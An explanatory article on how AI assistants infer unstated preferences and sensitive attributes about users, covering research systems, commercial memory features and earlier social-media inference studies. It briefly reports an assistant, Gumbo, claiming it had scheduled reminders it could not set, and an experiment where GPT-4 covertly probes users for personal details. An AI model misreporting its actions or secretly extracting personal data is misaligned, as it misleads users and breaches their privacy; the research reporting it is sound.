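# Privacy limits on assistants that infer unstated preferences about their users

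## What is an unstated preference, and how does an assistant infer one?

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks for one person across many parts of life. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Since 2024 their makers have added features that carry information from one conversation into later ones, so that the assistant can tailor its answers to the user. The user supplied some of that information on purpose. The assistant also draws some conclusions about her that she never stated, for instance that she likes quiet places or that money is tight this month.

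Inferring unstated preferences is useful because few people state everything they want. It also creates a privacy problem, because preferences are correlated with health, religion, income and sexual orientation. An assistant that infers a preference may also infer the personal fact behind it.

Hanna, an invented user, travels for an engineering firm and leaves her errands to an assistant. Her requests over five weeks might look like this.

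| Week | What Hanna said or did | What the assistant stored | What it could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked for a hotel in Lyon. Of the two on offer she booked the one in a back street, €45 dearer | Trip to Lyon in March, name of the hotel | Will pay more for quiet |
| 2 | Asked for a table for four and turned down a restaurant with live music | Dinner for four on the 14th | Dislikes noise |
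| 4 | Asked for a hotel in Turin and again took the quieter, dearer one | Trip to Turin in April, name of the hotel | Will pay more for quiet (now more certain) |
| 5 | Asked for help moving a 9 a.m. meeting, adding "rough night again" | The meeting is now at 2 p.m. | Sleeps badly, perhaps for a medical reason |

Each of Hanna's messages and bookings is an *observation*, a record of something the user said or did. A *memory* is a fact, such as the trip to Turin, that the assistant stores in one session and retrieves in a later one. An *inference* is a conclusion about the user that goes beyond anything she stated. (In computer science, the word also means running a trained model.) One kind of inference, such as "will pay more for quiet", is an *unstated preference*, something the user's behaviour suggests she wants or favours but that she has not said. Technical papers call it a latent preference.

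The guess about Hanna's sleep is also an inference, but not about a preference. It concerns a *sensitive attribute*, a fact about a person that commonly does harm when exposed, such as a health condition, a religion, a sexual orientation or a debt. An assistant's *user model* of Hanna is all the facts and inferences it stores about her.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, describe memory and inference as successive hops away from what the user typed. The first hop extracts explicit facts from her messages, which deployed products call memories. The second derives conclusions from those facts. In their example, Alice asks ChatGPT to help with a short email requesting sick leave from her manager. She has not described her role at work, her relationship with the manager or her health, but a language model can plausibly infer all three. The email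 itself contains little information about these things, so the model draws on general knowledge of workplaces and of the people who write such emails. In an illustration of Monteiro and colleagues' own software, the system infers with 78% confidence that a user may feel pressure to work while ill, based on a request to edit a sick-leave note and a promise to send a client handoff that evening.

Hanna can check a memory by recalling what she said, but that isn't enough to check an inference, which can be wrong even if the assistant quoted her correctly at every step. And if she deletes the Lyon trip from the assistant's store, the conclusion that she pays for quiet may survive, because the Turin booking and the restaurant also support it.

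### Learning a preference from choices

Economists and AI researchers have a standard mathematical form for the step from Hanna's bookings to her taste for quiet. An observer begins with several hypotheses about what a person wants and gives each one a probability. The observer assumes that she tends to pick what suits her, though not every time. Each choice she makes then raises the probability of the hypotheses under which that choice was likely, and lowers the others:

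P(θ | choices) ∝ P(θ) × Π [ exp(β·u_θ(choice)) / Σ exp(β·u_θ(option)) ]

Here θ is a hypothesis about what Hanna wants, and P(θ) is its probability before she chose anything. The utility u_θ(option) is a number for how much someone with those wants would value an option. The sum Σ runs over the options on offer, so the fraction is the probability that such a person would make the choice Hanna made. The product Π multiplies the fractions for all her choices. The number β is how reliably people choose what they value. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β grows they become almost certain to pick the option they value most. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer must rescale the results to add up to 100%.

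Suppose an observer considers two hypotheses about Hanna, "wants quiet" and "wants a low price", and gives each a probability of 50%. The option that a hypothesis favours has utility 2, the other has utility 0, and β = 1. If Hanna wants quiet, she books the quiet, more expensive hotel with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%. If she wants a low price, she books it with probability 1 / 8.39, or 12%. Because the hypotheses started out equally likely, her booking the quiet hotel raises the probability of "wants quiet" to 88%. When she makes the same choice in Turin, the observer updates again, and the probability rises to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²), or 98%.

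Within the model, two ordinary bookings are therefore enough for near-certainty, but small changes to the assumptions matter a good deal. If β is 0.5, meaning the person chooses more carelessly, one booking raises the probability of "wants quiet" only to 73%. If the observer had instead started by assuming that only one traveller in ten puts quiet first, one booking would raise it to 45% and two to 86%. Booking a cheap, noisy hotel on the third trip would exactly cancel the evidence from one quiet booking.

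The formula also divides probability only among the hypotheses it includes. Suppose we add a third, that Hanna wants to be near her client's office, and the quiet hotel is also the nearer one. After one booking, "wants quiet" and "wants to be near the client" are at 47% each and "wants a low price" is at 6%. More bookings of the same kind will push "wants a low price" toward zero but will never separate the other two. The inference also depends on which options Hanna had. If the cheap hotel in Turin was full and she had only one room to choose from, the fraction equals 1 under every hypothesis, so her booking is not evidence of what she wants. An assistant that does not know the hotel was full will still count it as evidence.

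### The General User Model

In a laboratory example, somebody writes down the hypotheses and utilities beforehand. Nobody can do that for the whole of a person's life. Assistants built on language models instead read what the user did and write their conclusions as sentences. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, called a General User Model (GUM), that covers whatever a person does on a computer. It takes in anything that a language or vision model can read, such as screenshots, notifications or emails, and produces a list of *propositions*, which are plain sentences about the user, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. When a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen, the GUM records that the user has an invitation to a wedding, at confidence 1.0. It also infers that the user needs to buy or rent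 a suit, at 0.4, though nobody mentioned a suit.

When the user types or clicks, a small program takes a screenshot. A vision model transcribes what changed and describes what the user was doing. An audit step then tries to discard material that the user would not expect the system to keep. The remaining material is processed in three stages, mostly by a language model.

In the *propose* stage, the model first writes out its reasoning about the observation. In one example, the user keeps switching between a draft paper and a video of an ice cream recipe, and the model reasons that the user seems distracted. It then writes the proposition ("User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing") and rates its confidence in it from 1 to 10. Shaikh and colleagues ask the model for this number directly because probabilities taken from its internal scores tend to be too high. The model also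 rates how quickly the proposition will become outdated. "User is eating ice cream" should become outdated sooner than "User is a Ph.D. student".

The *retrieve* stage searches the stored propositions for any related to the new one. A quick first search matches words, gives older propositions exponentially less weight, and limits near-duplicates so that the results vary. The language model then labels each candidate as identical, similar or unrelated.

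In the *revise* stage, the model reads the new proposition alongside similar old ones, with the evidence for each, and rewrites them. The proposition about recipes and writing had a confidence of 6. A new proposition, that the user sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, also has a confidence of 6. The model merges them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. Contradictory evidence can also lower a proposition's confidence. If it falls to zero, the proposition stays in the store for transparency, but ordinary searches no longer return it. In such a system, a mistaken guess about Hanna's health would stop influencing her assistant once its confidence reached zero, but it would remain on disk.

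Shaikh and colleagues draw on probabilistic accounts of how two people build shared knowledge in conversation, and they say that a language model's learning from its input can "loosely" count as Bayesian updating. The comparison is indeed loose, because two independent pieces of evidence that would each raise a probability from 50% to 60% should together raise it only to 69%, but the confidence in the ice cream example ends at the top of the scale. A GUM's confidence is a number that a language model wrote after reading some text, so whether it means anything has to be tested by experiment.

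### How accurate the propositions were

In the larger of two tests by Shaikh and colleagues, 18 people, most of them from an academic institution, each fed their last 200 emails through a GUM in order of arrival. Each person then marked 30 propositions as true or false. Ten came from the full system, ten from a version that could not search its older propositions, and ten from a version that could neither search nor revise them.

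Participants judged 76% of the full system's propositions accurate on average, and all of the propositions with the highest confidence. Examples were that one participant was probably a frequent traveller, given the emails about airline bonuses, and that another found a research website's notifications annoying. The cut-down versions were about as accurate, at 73% and 74%. Shaikh and colleagues point out that uninteresting propositions can easily be accurate, so they also had participants rank the propositions against one another. The full system won 62% of its comparisons, against 46% and 42% for the cut-down versions.

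It is less clear whether the system's stated confidences can be trusted. The Brier score measures the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The full system scored 0.17 and the version without search 0.36, which shows that comparing new evidence with old helps. But giving every proposition the same 76% confidence would have scored 0.18. In the second test, in which a GUM monitored five people's screens, accuracy was 79% and the Brier score was 0.28. That is worse than answering 50% every time, although Shaikh and colleagues describe the result as calibrated. Most of the error came from too little confidence, as the system marked many propositions as doubtful that the participants then confirmed.

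Shaikh and colleagues prefer an assistant to err toward underconfidence because it is then less likely to interrupt with a wrong assumption. This complicates privacy, though, because they noticed that the propositions people found uncomfortably accurate often had low confidence. Dropping whatever the assistant is unsure of may not protect its user, since much of what the system was unsure of in these tests was true.

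Because email shows only part of a person's life, some GUMs gave too much weight to one hobby or a recent purchase. One participant's model treated a phishing message as evidence of the participant's own interests. As in the example of the full hotel in Turin, the system misread the circumstances that produced the trace.

### What the users got out of it

For the five-person test, Shaikh and colleagues built an assistant, Gumbo, on top of the GUM. It observed for a day without showing anything, then offered suggestions for four days, completing the work in advance where it could. One participant was about to move across the country with a roommate. Gumbo made a plan that started from the move-in date and accounted for their budget and the participant's worries about the move, although half of the conversation with the roommate was not in English. Another participant tended to start an outline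 document for each new idea, and Gumbo made one, in the right format, for a framework the participant had only been reading about. A third enjoyed planning trips. The GUM had recorded this, and Gumbo offered a few ideas for the honeymoon but left the planning to the participant.

None of the five participants had asked for help. The strongest argument for inferring preferences is that a system that waits for instructions cannot help with a need the user has not put into words. The participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, and two of them wanted to keep the system after the study. About a fifth of the suggestions were on the right track but poorly executed. In one case, Gumbo reported that it had scheduled reminders when it had no way to do so. The participants were also acquaintances of the research team, or acquaintances of acquaintances, and one said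 the installation would never have happened without that trust. The test therefore shows what the technique can do for willing people, but it provides very little evidence of how many people would be willing.

Gumbo also shows how an inference turns into an action. For each possible suggestion the language model estimates the probability p that the user would find it valuable, the benefit B if so, the cost C_FP of a useless interruption and the cost C_FN of keeping quiet about something useful. Gumbo interrupts when p·B − (1 − p)·C_FP is greater than −p·C_FN. Rearranged, the condition is

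p > C_FP / (B + C_FP + C_FN)

With a benefit of 6 and both costs at 2, Gumbo needs a probability of only 20% to make a suggestion. Acting on a guess that is probably wrong is sensible when a wrong guess only makes the user glance at a notification. However, the rule includes the costs of speaking up and of staying silent, with no separate term for what a suggestion would expose. If Hanna's assistant suggested a sleep clinic while she was sharing her screen with a client, the harm would depend little on whether she found the suggestion useful.

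Some participants disliked the user model itself, whatever they thought of the suggestions. They confirmed propositions such as that one participant was unhappy at work and that another was struggling to fix bugs in a research project. One participant found such propositions judgemental. Another felt that the system had understood the stress of an overflowing inbox, and a third would have hidden the propositions about ability and kept the suggestions.

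### What ChatGPT wrote down about its users

The GUM is a research system designed to infer as much as it can. Products on the market have been more modest, at least in what they store. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from inside one of these products. It examines the chat histories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, mainly in the United States and Europe, who obtained copies under European data protection law and donated them to research. The histories show each time ChatGPT wrote an entry to its list of saved memories. There were 2,050 entries, from 65 of the 80 users.

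ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without a request from the user. Dash and colleagues got this figure by searching the users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", which they found in only 84 cases. The search would miss requests in unusual wording, so the true share may be slightly lower.

Of the entries, 28% held personal data as European law defines it, and 7% held data from the law's specially protected categories, mostly health. Among participants, 54% had at least one entry in a protected category, and 35% had one about their health. OpenAI's stated policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information on its own initiative. These percentages are approximate because a language model, GPT-4o, classified the entries, and it agreed with the human checkers only 74% of the time.

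It agreed with them far more often, 93% of the time, when it looked for psychological content, such as emotions, beliefs and intentions. It found such content in 52% of the entries, including one that recorded a user's fear of failure over career decisions. Desires, which included preferences, wishes and goals, were by far the most common kind. They appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, or about 38% of everything ChatGPT stored. Passing moods were much rarer. Dash and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for this. Broad interest categories are enough for an advertising platform, but an assistant that works with one person for years needs information about that person's goals.

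Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in the user's context, and they conclude that the portrait is largely faithful. But the 84% is the average share of a memory's words that appear anywhere in the user's history, including earlier memories, so a false sentence made up of words the user had once used would score well. The share falls to 47% when each memory is compared only with the message that triggered it. In a more informative check, GPT-4o read each memory alongside the user's history and rated how well the memory followed from it. It classed 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings arose because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o did not see.

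About a fifth of the list, then, went beyond what people had said. For example, a user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy through the day, and ChatGPT stored that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. Another asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." The judge called that entry weakly supported, and the user had not in fact said it. It is still a fairly good guess, because most people who ask for bands like Nirvana do like Nirvana, and an observer using the formula above would have given it a high probability. But ChatGPT stored it as a flat statement, in the same list and the same tone as the facts the user had given, whereas a GUM would have attached a confidence and a pointer to the evidence. If the user had been making a playlist for his daughter, nothing in the entry would show that it had been a guess.

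That list combines the two hops that Monteiro and colleagues separate. "Memory" refers to where a product stores information, and some of that information is inferred.

### How the main assistants store memories now

The entries that Dash and colleagues studied came from ChatGPT's older memory system, which OpenAI has since redesigned. That system, called saved memories, launched in April 2024 and stored individual notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement from June 2026, ChatGPT wrote these notes only on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. The donated histories don't fit that description well, unless the cue was usually something other than an instruction. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that builds a picture of the user from many past conversations. The June 2026 version bases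 all of memory on this process. It also updates entries as time passes, so that "going to Singapore in July" later becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026".

In an OpenAI demonstration similar to Hanna's case, a user asks ChatGPT for help with a work trip to Singapore. ChatGPT's memory of earlier travel planning includes that the user enjoys wildlife photography, wants strong air conditioning and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar, and it builds the itinerary around those tastes. OpenAI lists "implicit preferences" among the things memory should follow, and gives the modest example that someone who mentions living near San Francisco should get local suggestions.

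According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Users can view and correct a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI states that the summary is not complete. It can leave out minor details, details that do not suit a summary, and details from sources that ChatGPT does not show one by one. The old list was cruder, but users could read all of it. Removing information has also become more laborious. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring a subject up less often but deletes nothing at the source. To remove a saved memory completely, the user has to delete the entry, the chat it came from and the information anywhere else it appears.

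Claude used to condense a user's conversations into a summary once a day. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that since August 2026 Claude has instead saved separate topics during conversations, and that users can open, edit or delete each one. By default, Claude does not store subjects such as health, ethnicity, religious belief, politics or gender identity. Users can switch these on, for example to avoid repeatedly explaining a gluten allergy, and they then see a notice each time Claude saves information about such a subject. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that Claude never stores certain information, even on request, including government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status. The same page explains that each project has a separate memory and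 that deleting a conversation does not remove the memories Claude made from it.

These exclusions are based on subject matter, so they would keep "has a sleep disorder" out of Hanna's file but would probably allow "prefers quiet hotels and afternoon meetings", which is about travel and work.

Google's Gemini uses information that users explicitly ask it to remember and, less visibly, context it selects itself. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* tells users how to enter things they want remembered, such as not owning a car. Google explains that, with the optional Personal Intelligence feature, Gemini looks at each prompt together with the user's instructions, past chats and connected Google apps, and determines which of them could help with the answer. Until recently, users had no easy way to see the information that had built up. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary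 to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google began to roll out a page where users can view, edit and delete that information. The page is officially for adults in the United States on a paid plan, though it also worked on a free account elsewhere.

The companies' advertising has moved in the same direction as the designs. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) traces how it went from promising to spare people from having to repeat information, in early 2024, to promising to get to know them. In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that the company's Copilot assistant "remembers not just what you said, but who you are", which advertises inference as well as memory. User models have also begun to move between companies. Google released a tool in March 2026 for importing a person's memories from a rival assistant, and Claude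 has an experimental feature that imports and exports them. In Google's demonstration, the user pastes in a block of text that describes itself as "a durable synthesis" of the stored memories and that, as Gaertner observes, the user did not write.

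## How much can be inferred from a few traces of behaviour?

Shaikh and colleagues tested whether a system's statements about its users were true, but not how often ordinary behaviour reveals a person's health, religion or sexual orientation. Much of the evidence on that question is older than AI assistants and comes from social media, where researchers could compare what people clicked with what they had declared about themselves.

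### Facebook likes

Facebook users can click "Like" on the page of a musician, a shop or a slogan. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. The volunteers used an app, myPersonality, which also supplied their profiles and psychological test results. Half of the volunteers had 68 Likes or fewer.

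Kosinski and colleagues built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and put a 1 wherever the person had clicked. They compressed the columns into 100 patterns of Likes that tend to occur together (30 for the attributes with the least data). They then used regression to weight each pattern when predicting, say, religion. To avoid testing the method on the same people used to fit it, they fitted it on nine-tenths of the sample, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until everyone had been in a test group.

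| What the method had to tell apart | Where the true answer came from | People | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American or white | Researchers looked at profile pictures | 7,000, including other groups | 0.95 |
| Man or woman | Facebook profile | 57,505 | 0.93 |
| Gay or straight, men | "Interested in" field of the profile | 4.3% of men labelled gay | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | Facebook profile | 9,752 | 0.85 |
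| Christian or Muslim | Facebook profile | 18,833 | 0.82 |
| Gay or straight, women | "Interested in" field of the profile | 2.4% of women labelled gay | 0.75 |
| Uses alcohol, drugs or cigarettes, or not | Online survey | 856 to 1,211 | 0.65 to 0.73 |
| Parents separated before the user was 21, or not | Online survey | 766 | 0.60 |

The AUC is a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

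Few of these predictions relied on open declarations. For example, fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page such as "Being Gay". The method instead used popular Likes that were only moderately informative, such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. Each was a *proxy*, ordinary information that correlates with a sensitive attribute and so can stand in for it. Some proxies have no obvious link to what they predict, such as liking curly fries, which was among the best predictors of high intelligence. A user who wanted to hide his sexual orientation would therefore gain little by avoiding gay pages, and he could not know which of his other Likes to avoid.

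To find out how much data the method needs, Kosinski and colleagues took 500 users with at least 300 Likes each and made predictions from random subsets of 1 to 300 Likes. A single Like gave predictions somewhat better than chance, and each further Like improved them by less than the one before. They plotted these results only for gender, age and the personality trait of openness, so the plot does not show how many Likes it takes to predict sexual orientation or religion.

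### What a high score means for one person

The AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.88 means that, given one gay man and one straight man chosen at random from the sample, the method has an 88% chance of giving the gay man the higher score.

Picking out the gay man from a pair in which exactly one is gay is easier than judging a single profile, where nothing is known in advance. The abstract by Kosinski and colleagues nevertheless describes the result as telling gay and straight men apart correctly "in 88% of cases", and later work has simplified it further. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, for example, summarises it as the ability to predict sexuality in more than 80% of cases. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample had the label "gay", so a program that called every man straight, without using any data, would be right 95.7% of the time, although its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

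To judge a single guess, one also needs to know the test's sensitivity, its specificity and the trait's base rate. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the trait whom the test flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without the trait whom it does not flag. The base rate is the share of all people who have the trait. Suppose an assistant like Hanna's checks 10,000 users for a medical condition that 2% of people have, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

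| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 people the test flags, 160 (14%) have the condition. The test wrongly flags only a tenth of the healthy users, but that tenth is still more people than all the users who have the condition, because most users are healthy.

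This is a good test by the standards of the table of Likes. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a test with these error rates has an AUC of 0.93, the same as the figure for telling men from women. Women were 62% of the sample, so if the test were used to identify women, 93% of the people it flagged would be women. The error rates are the same in both cases, so the difference between 93% and 14% comes entirely from the base rate. On the same bell-curve assumption, a method with the AUC of 0.88 reported for gay men, set to a specificity of 90%, would flag 65% of the gay men in the sample, and about 23% of the men it flagged would be gay.

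An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence, but the test then misses more cases. Gigerenzer (2017), in *Can search engine data save lives from pancreatic cancer?*, discusses an extreme example. Microsoft researchers tried to detect pancreatic cancer from people's web searches, and reported that their method could find 5% to 15% of cases with false-positive rates between 0.00001 and 0.0001. Suppose that one searcher in 10,000 has the disease and the method finds a tenth of cases. Among 100,000 searchers, it would find one of the ten patients and wrongly flag between one and ten healthy people. Even with such low false-positive rates, a flagged person would have at most an even chance of having the disease.

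For traits that vary by degree, researchers usually report a correlation, r, between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Kosinski and colleagues reached 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness and only 0.17 for satisfaction with life. They point out that 0.43 is close to 0.50, the correlation between people's scores when they take the openness questionnaire twice. The small gap reflects the short questionnaire's low reliability as well as the predictive value of the Likes. Their other personality results are typical of the field. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, which put the correlations between online traces and the five main personality traits at 0.29 to 0.40.

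*Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) used a sample of 2,623 Americans whose incomes matched the national distribution. Likes and status updates alone predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43, and adding demographic facts raised it to 0.49. For bell-shaped data, a correlation of 0.43 means that someone the method places in the richer half of the population belongs there 64% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss.

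A lift of that size is worth money to an advertiser. Scientific American's *Viagra ads and NSA watch lists* describes a made-up company that screens emails and searches for likely Viagra customers and is paid according to the fraction of its ads that reach the right people. Such a company would gain from raising that fraction from 2% to 14%, and would have no commercial reason to worry about the 86% of ads that still reached the wrong people.

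### Friends

In 2007, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to predict users' sexual orientation from what their friends said about themselves, which users control even less than their own likes. Their paper, *Gaydar*, appeared in *First Monday*, volume 14, number 10 (2009).

Jernigan and Mistree analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles from the MIT network. According to the abstract, which FlowingData reproduces, the percentage of a user's friends who identified as gay men was strongly correlated with the user's own orientation. Gay men had about seven times as many gay friends as straight men. Jernigan and Mistree fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns such a percentage into a probability.

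According to the blog post *ネットの友だちを見れば誰がゲイか分かる* (2009), the students fitted their program on 1,544 men who said on Facebook that they were straight, 21 who said they were bisexual and 33 who said they were gay. They then applied it to 947 people who had not stated an orientation. The program picked out all ten men in this group whom the students privately knew to be gay. It did not work for lesbians or bisexual people.

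The program identified all ten gay men in the test, but a program that finds only three-quarters of gay men would still do so about once in 18 attempts. More importantly, the students could not check most of their predictions, as Discover's *Computer Program Can "Out" Gay Facebook Users* notes, quoting the *Boston Globe*. The test gives an estimate of how often the program recognises gay men (its sensitivity) but not of how often it correctly rules out straight men (its specificity), so the result would have been the same if the program had also flagged a hundred straight men.

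The study does establish that a man who posts nothing about himself can still become predictable when his friends are open about themselves. Times Higher Education's *‘Too much information’* quotes the students' conclusion that the work shows "how little control one has over one's own privacy in online communities". An assistant with access to someone's contacts, calendar and email has similar material.

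### The Target story

The most famous inference of this kind concerns a teenager in Minnesota whose father supposedly learned of her pregnancy from Target's advertising. The story comes from *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a *New York Times Magazine* article about the American retailer. Parts of the story are well documented, but the best-known part, how the father found out, is not.

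Andrew Pole, a statistician at Target, described the pregnancy-prediction project to Duhigg on the record, having presented it at an industry conference in 2010. Pole compared the purchases of women on Target's baby-shower registry with the due dates they had disclosed there. These women bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, for example, and supplements such as calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. Pole used purchases of about 25 products to give each shopper a pregnancy score and an estimated due date. He applied the method to all regular female shoppers in the national database and produced a list of tens of thousands who were probably pregnant.

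Duhigg does not report how many of the shoppers Target predicted were pregnant actually were. His article gives one figure, an 87% chance of pregnancy, but it comes from a Target employee's example about a fictional shopper named Jenny Ward.

In the incident Duhigg reported, an angry man showed the manager of a Target store near Minneapolis the coupons for baby clothes and cribs his daughter had received. When the manager called some days later to apologise, the father said that she was due in August. Duhigg's source was one unnamed employee who took part in the conversation, and nothing in the account shows that Pole's score triggered the mailing. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements were inaccurate but declined to say which.

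Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*, traces the story's spread to a *Forbes* headline that stated as fact that Target had worked out the pregnancy before the father did. He also reports that Eric Siegel, who ran the conference where Pole spoke and had put Duhigg in touch with him, thinks the link between the girl and the model is unsubstantiated. Target deliberately mixed its baby offers with unrelated ones, such as lawn mowers, so that customers would not notice, and such a mailing should not have alarmed a father. This argument holds only if Target was already mixing its offers when the man complained. Duhigg describes the practice as a later response to women who reacted badly, but gives no date for it.

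The simplest objection is about base rates. In *Big Data* (Harford, 2014), Kaiser Fung, a data analyst who had built similar systems for retailers, points to "a huge false positive issue". Newspapers did not report on the women who received baby coupons and were not pregnant. Fung suspects that Target mixed in other offers simply because it knew that many of the recipients were not expecting a child. The story also gained details as it was retold. Harford says Target had analysed the daughter's purchases of unscented wipes and magnesium supplements, but Duhigg does not mention anything she bought.

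Target predicted pregnancies from shopping, and Pole's marketing colleagues found the predictions useful. The accuracy of those predictions is still unknown, and the incident with the father is not evidence either way.

### When the guess is wrong

A wrong guess about someone can hurt them as much as a right one if other people believe it, though debates about inference often treat error as reassuring because a company that guesses badly learns little. Citing the Target case, Kosinski and colleagues warn that coupons for maternity clothes could lead to tragedy if they reveal, or wrongly suggest, an unmarried woman's pregnancy to a family that considers it unacceptable.

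In the example of the medical condition, 160 people have a real illness exposed and 980 are wrongly identified as ill. If an insurer or employer treats everyone on the list as a risk, it harms 1,140 people, most of whom don't have the illness. A healthy person has no reason to suspect that anyone thinks she is ill, so she is less able to protect herself than someone who knows she has an illness to keep private. If she finds out, she may have to produce medical records to correct the error, and so lose some privacy over a condition she never had. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues gave misrepresentation as one of the two main reasons an inference about them felt uncomfortable.

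How an assistant stores its guesses affects this harm. If it saves a 14% guess to memory as an unqualified statement, as ChatGPT did with the user who "likes Nirvana", it will treat the guess as true in every later task.

### Language models and Reddit comments

The 2009 and 2013 methods needed data on thousands of people whose true attributes the researchers already knew, which few organisations have. A language model can infer attributes without such data because it already has general knowledge about people.

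Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, give the example of someone who complains online about always having to wait for "a hook turn" at a junction on his way to work. GPT-4 placed him in Melbourne, because a hook turn is a driving manoeuvre used mainly there. In a similar example from Monteiro and colleagues, knowing that someone is a software engineer at Google is enough to infer that she probably earns between $180,000 and $250,000.

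To measure this, Staab and colleagues collected 520 public profiles from the discussion site Reddit, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. They spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and labelling whatever they could infer about eight attributes. They also rated how certain they were of each label and how hard it was to infer. They kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of and asked nine language models to infer the same attributes from the comments.

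GPT-4 was the most accurate of the nine models. Its first guess matched the human labels 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It cost roughly a hundredth as much as human labellers and took a 240th of the time.

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
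| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

The location result is the most impressive, because the model had to name a place without a list to choose from. Sex is much easier to infer, with only two possible answers, and it supplies a quarter of all the labels. Leaving it out lowers the average accuracy from 85.5% to 81%. For age, occupation, education and income together, the average is 72%. The study did not include health, religion, sexual orientation or debt, so it provides less evidence about the most sensitive attributes than its headline figure might suggest.

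Some of the rest was hardly inference. The labellers gave about a quarter of the original labels the lowest difficulty rating, which mostly meant that the user had more or less stated the information directly. Monteiro and colleagues criticise earlier work generally for counting both extracting stated facts and deducing unstated ones as inference. Still, GPT-4's accuracy declined only moderately with difficulty. For location, age, occupation, place of birth and income combined, it was 85% on the easiest labels, 78% on the medium-difficulty ones and 69% on the hardest, of which there were few.

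The choice of what to test matters more. With 520 people and eight attributes there were 4,160 facts to find, but the labellers were confident about only a quarter of them, and GPT-4's 85.5% is its accuracy on that quarter. Staab and colleagues had no answers for scoring its guesses about the rest, where neither a human nor a model had much to go on. Someone who runs such a model over a whole website will get guesses of both kinds. The figure also measures agreement with careful human readers, who may have been wrong, so a model that noticed more than they did would be marked wrong for it.

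The comments were public and old, so the models may have seen them during training. Staab and colleagues checked for this and found that the models had memorised only a few common web addresses and quotations. This check is better at detecting copied text than at detecting whether a model has learned what a well-known user is like, and the researchers acknowledge that exact repetition is only part of what models retain.

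They also ran the comments through a commercial tool that blanks out names, places, ages, dates and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%, which is still high for text without any place names. The tool helped most where users had stated a fact directly, lowering accuracy on the easiest labels by 41 percentage points. It lowered accuracy on the hardest labels by only 8 points, because the clues there are slang or circumstances that no list of forbidden words covers.

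In a final experiment, Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 play a friendly chatbot secretly instructed to find out its user's age, sex and home location. For ethical reasons, GPT-4 also played the users, who were instructed not to reveal any of this. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot was right 59% of the time. Its accuracy was 68% on sex, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and 60% on location, which is far better than chance.

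### People's own conversations with chatbots

An assistant has better material for inferences about people than a Reddit forum does, because people write to it in private, over months, about whatever is on their minds. In the past two years, researchers have begun to study these conversations directly, often by asking people to donate their downloaded ChatGPT history.

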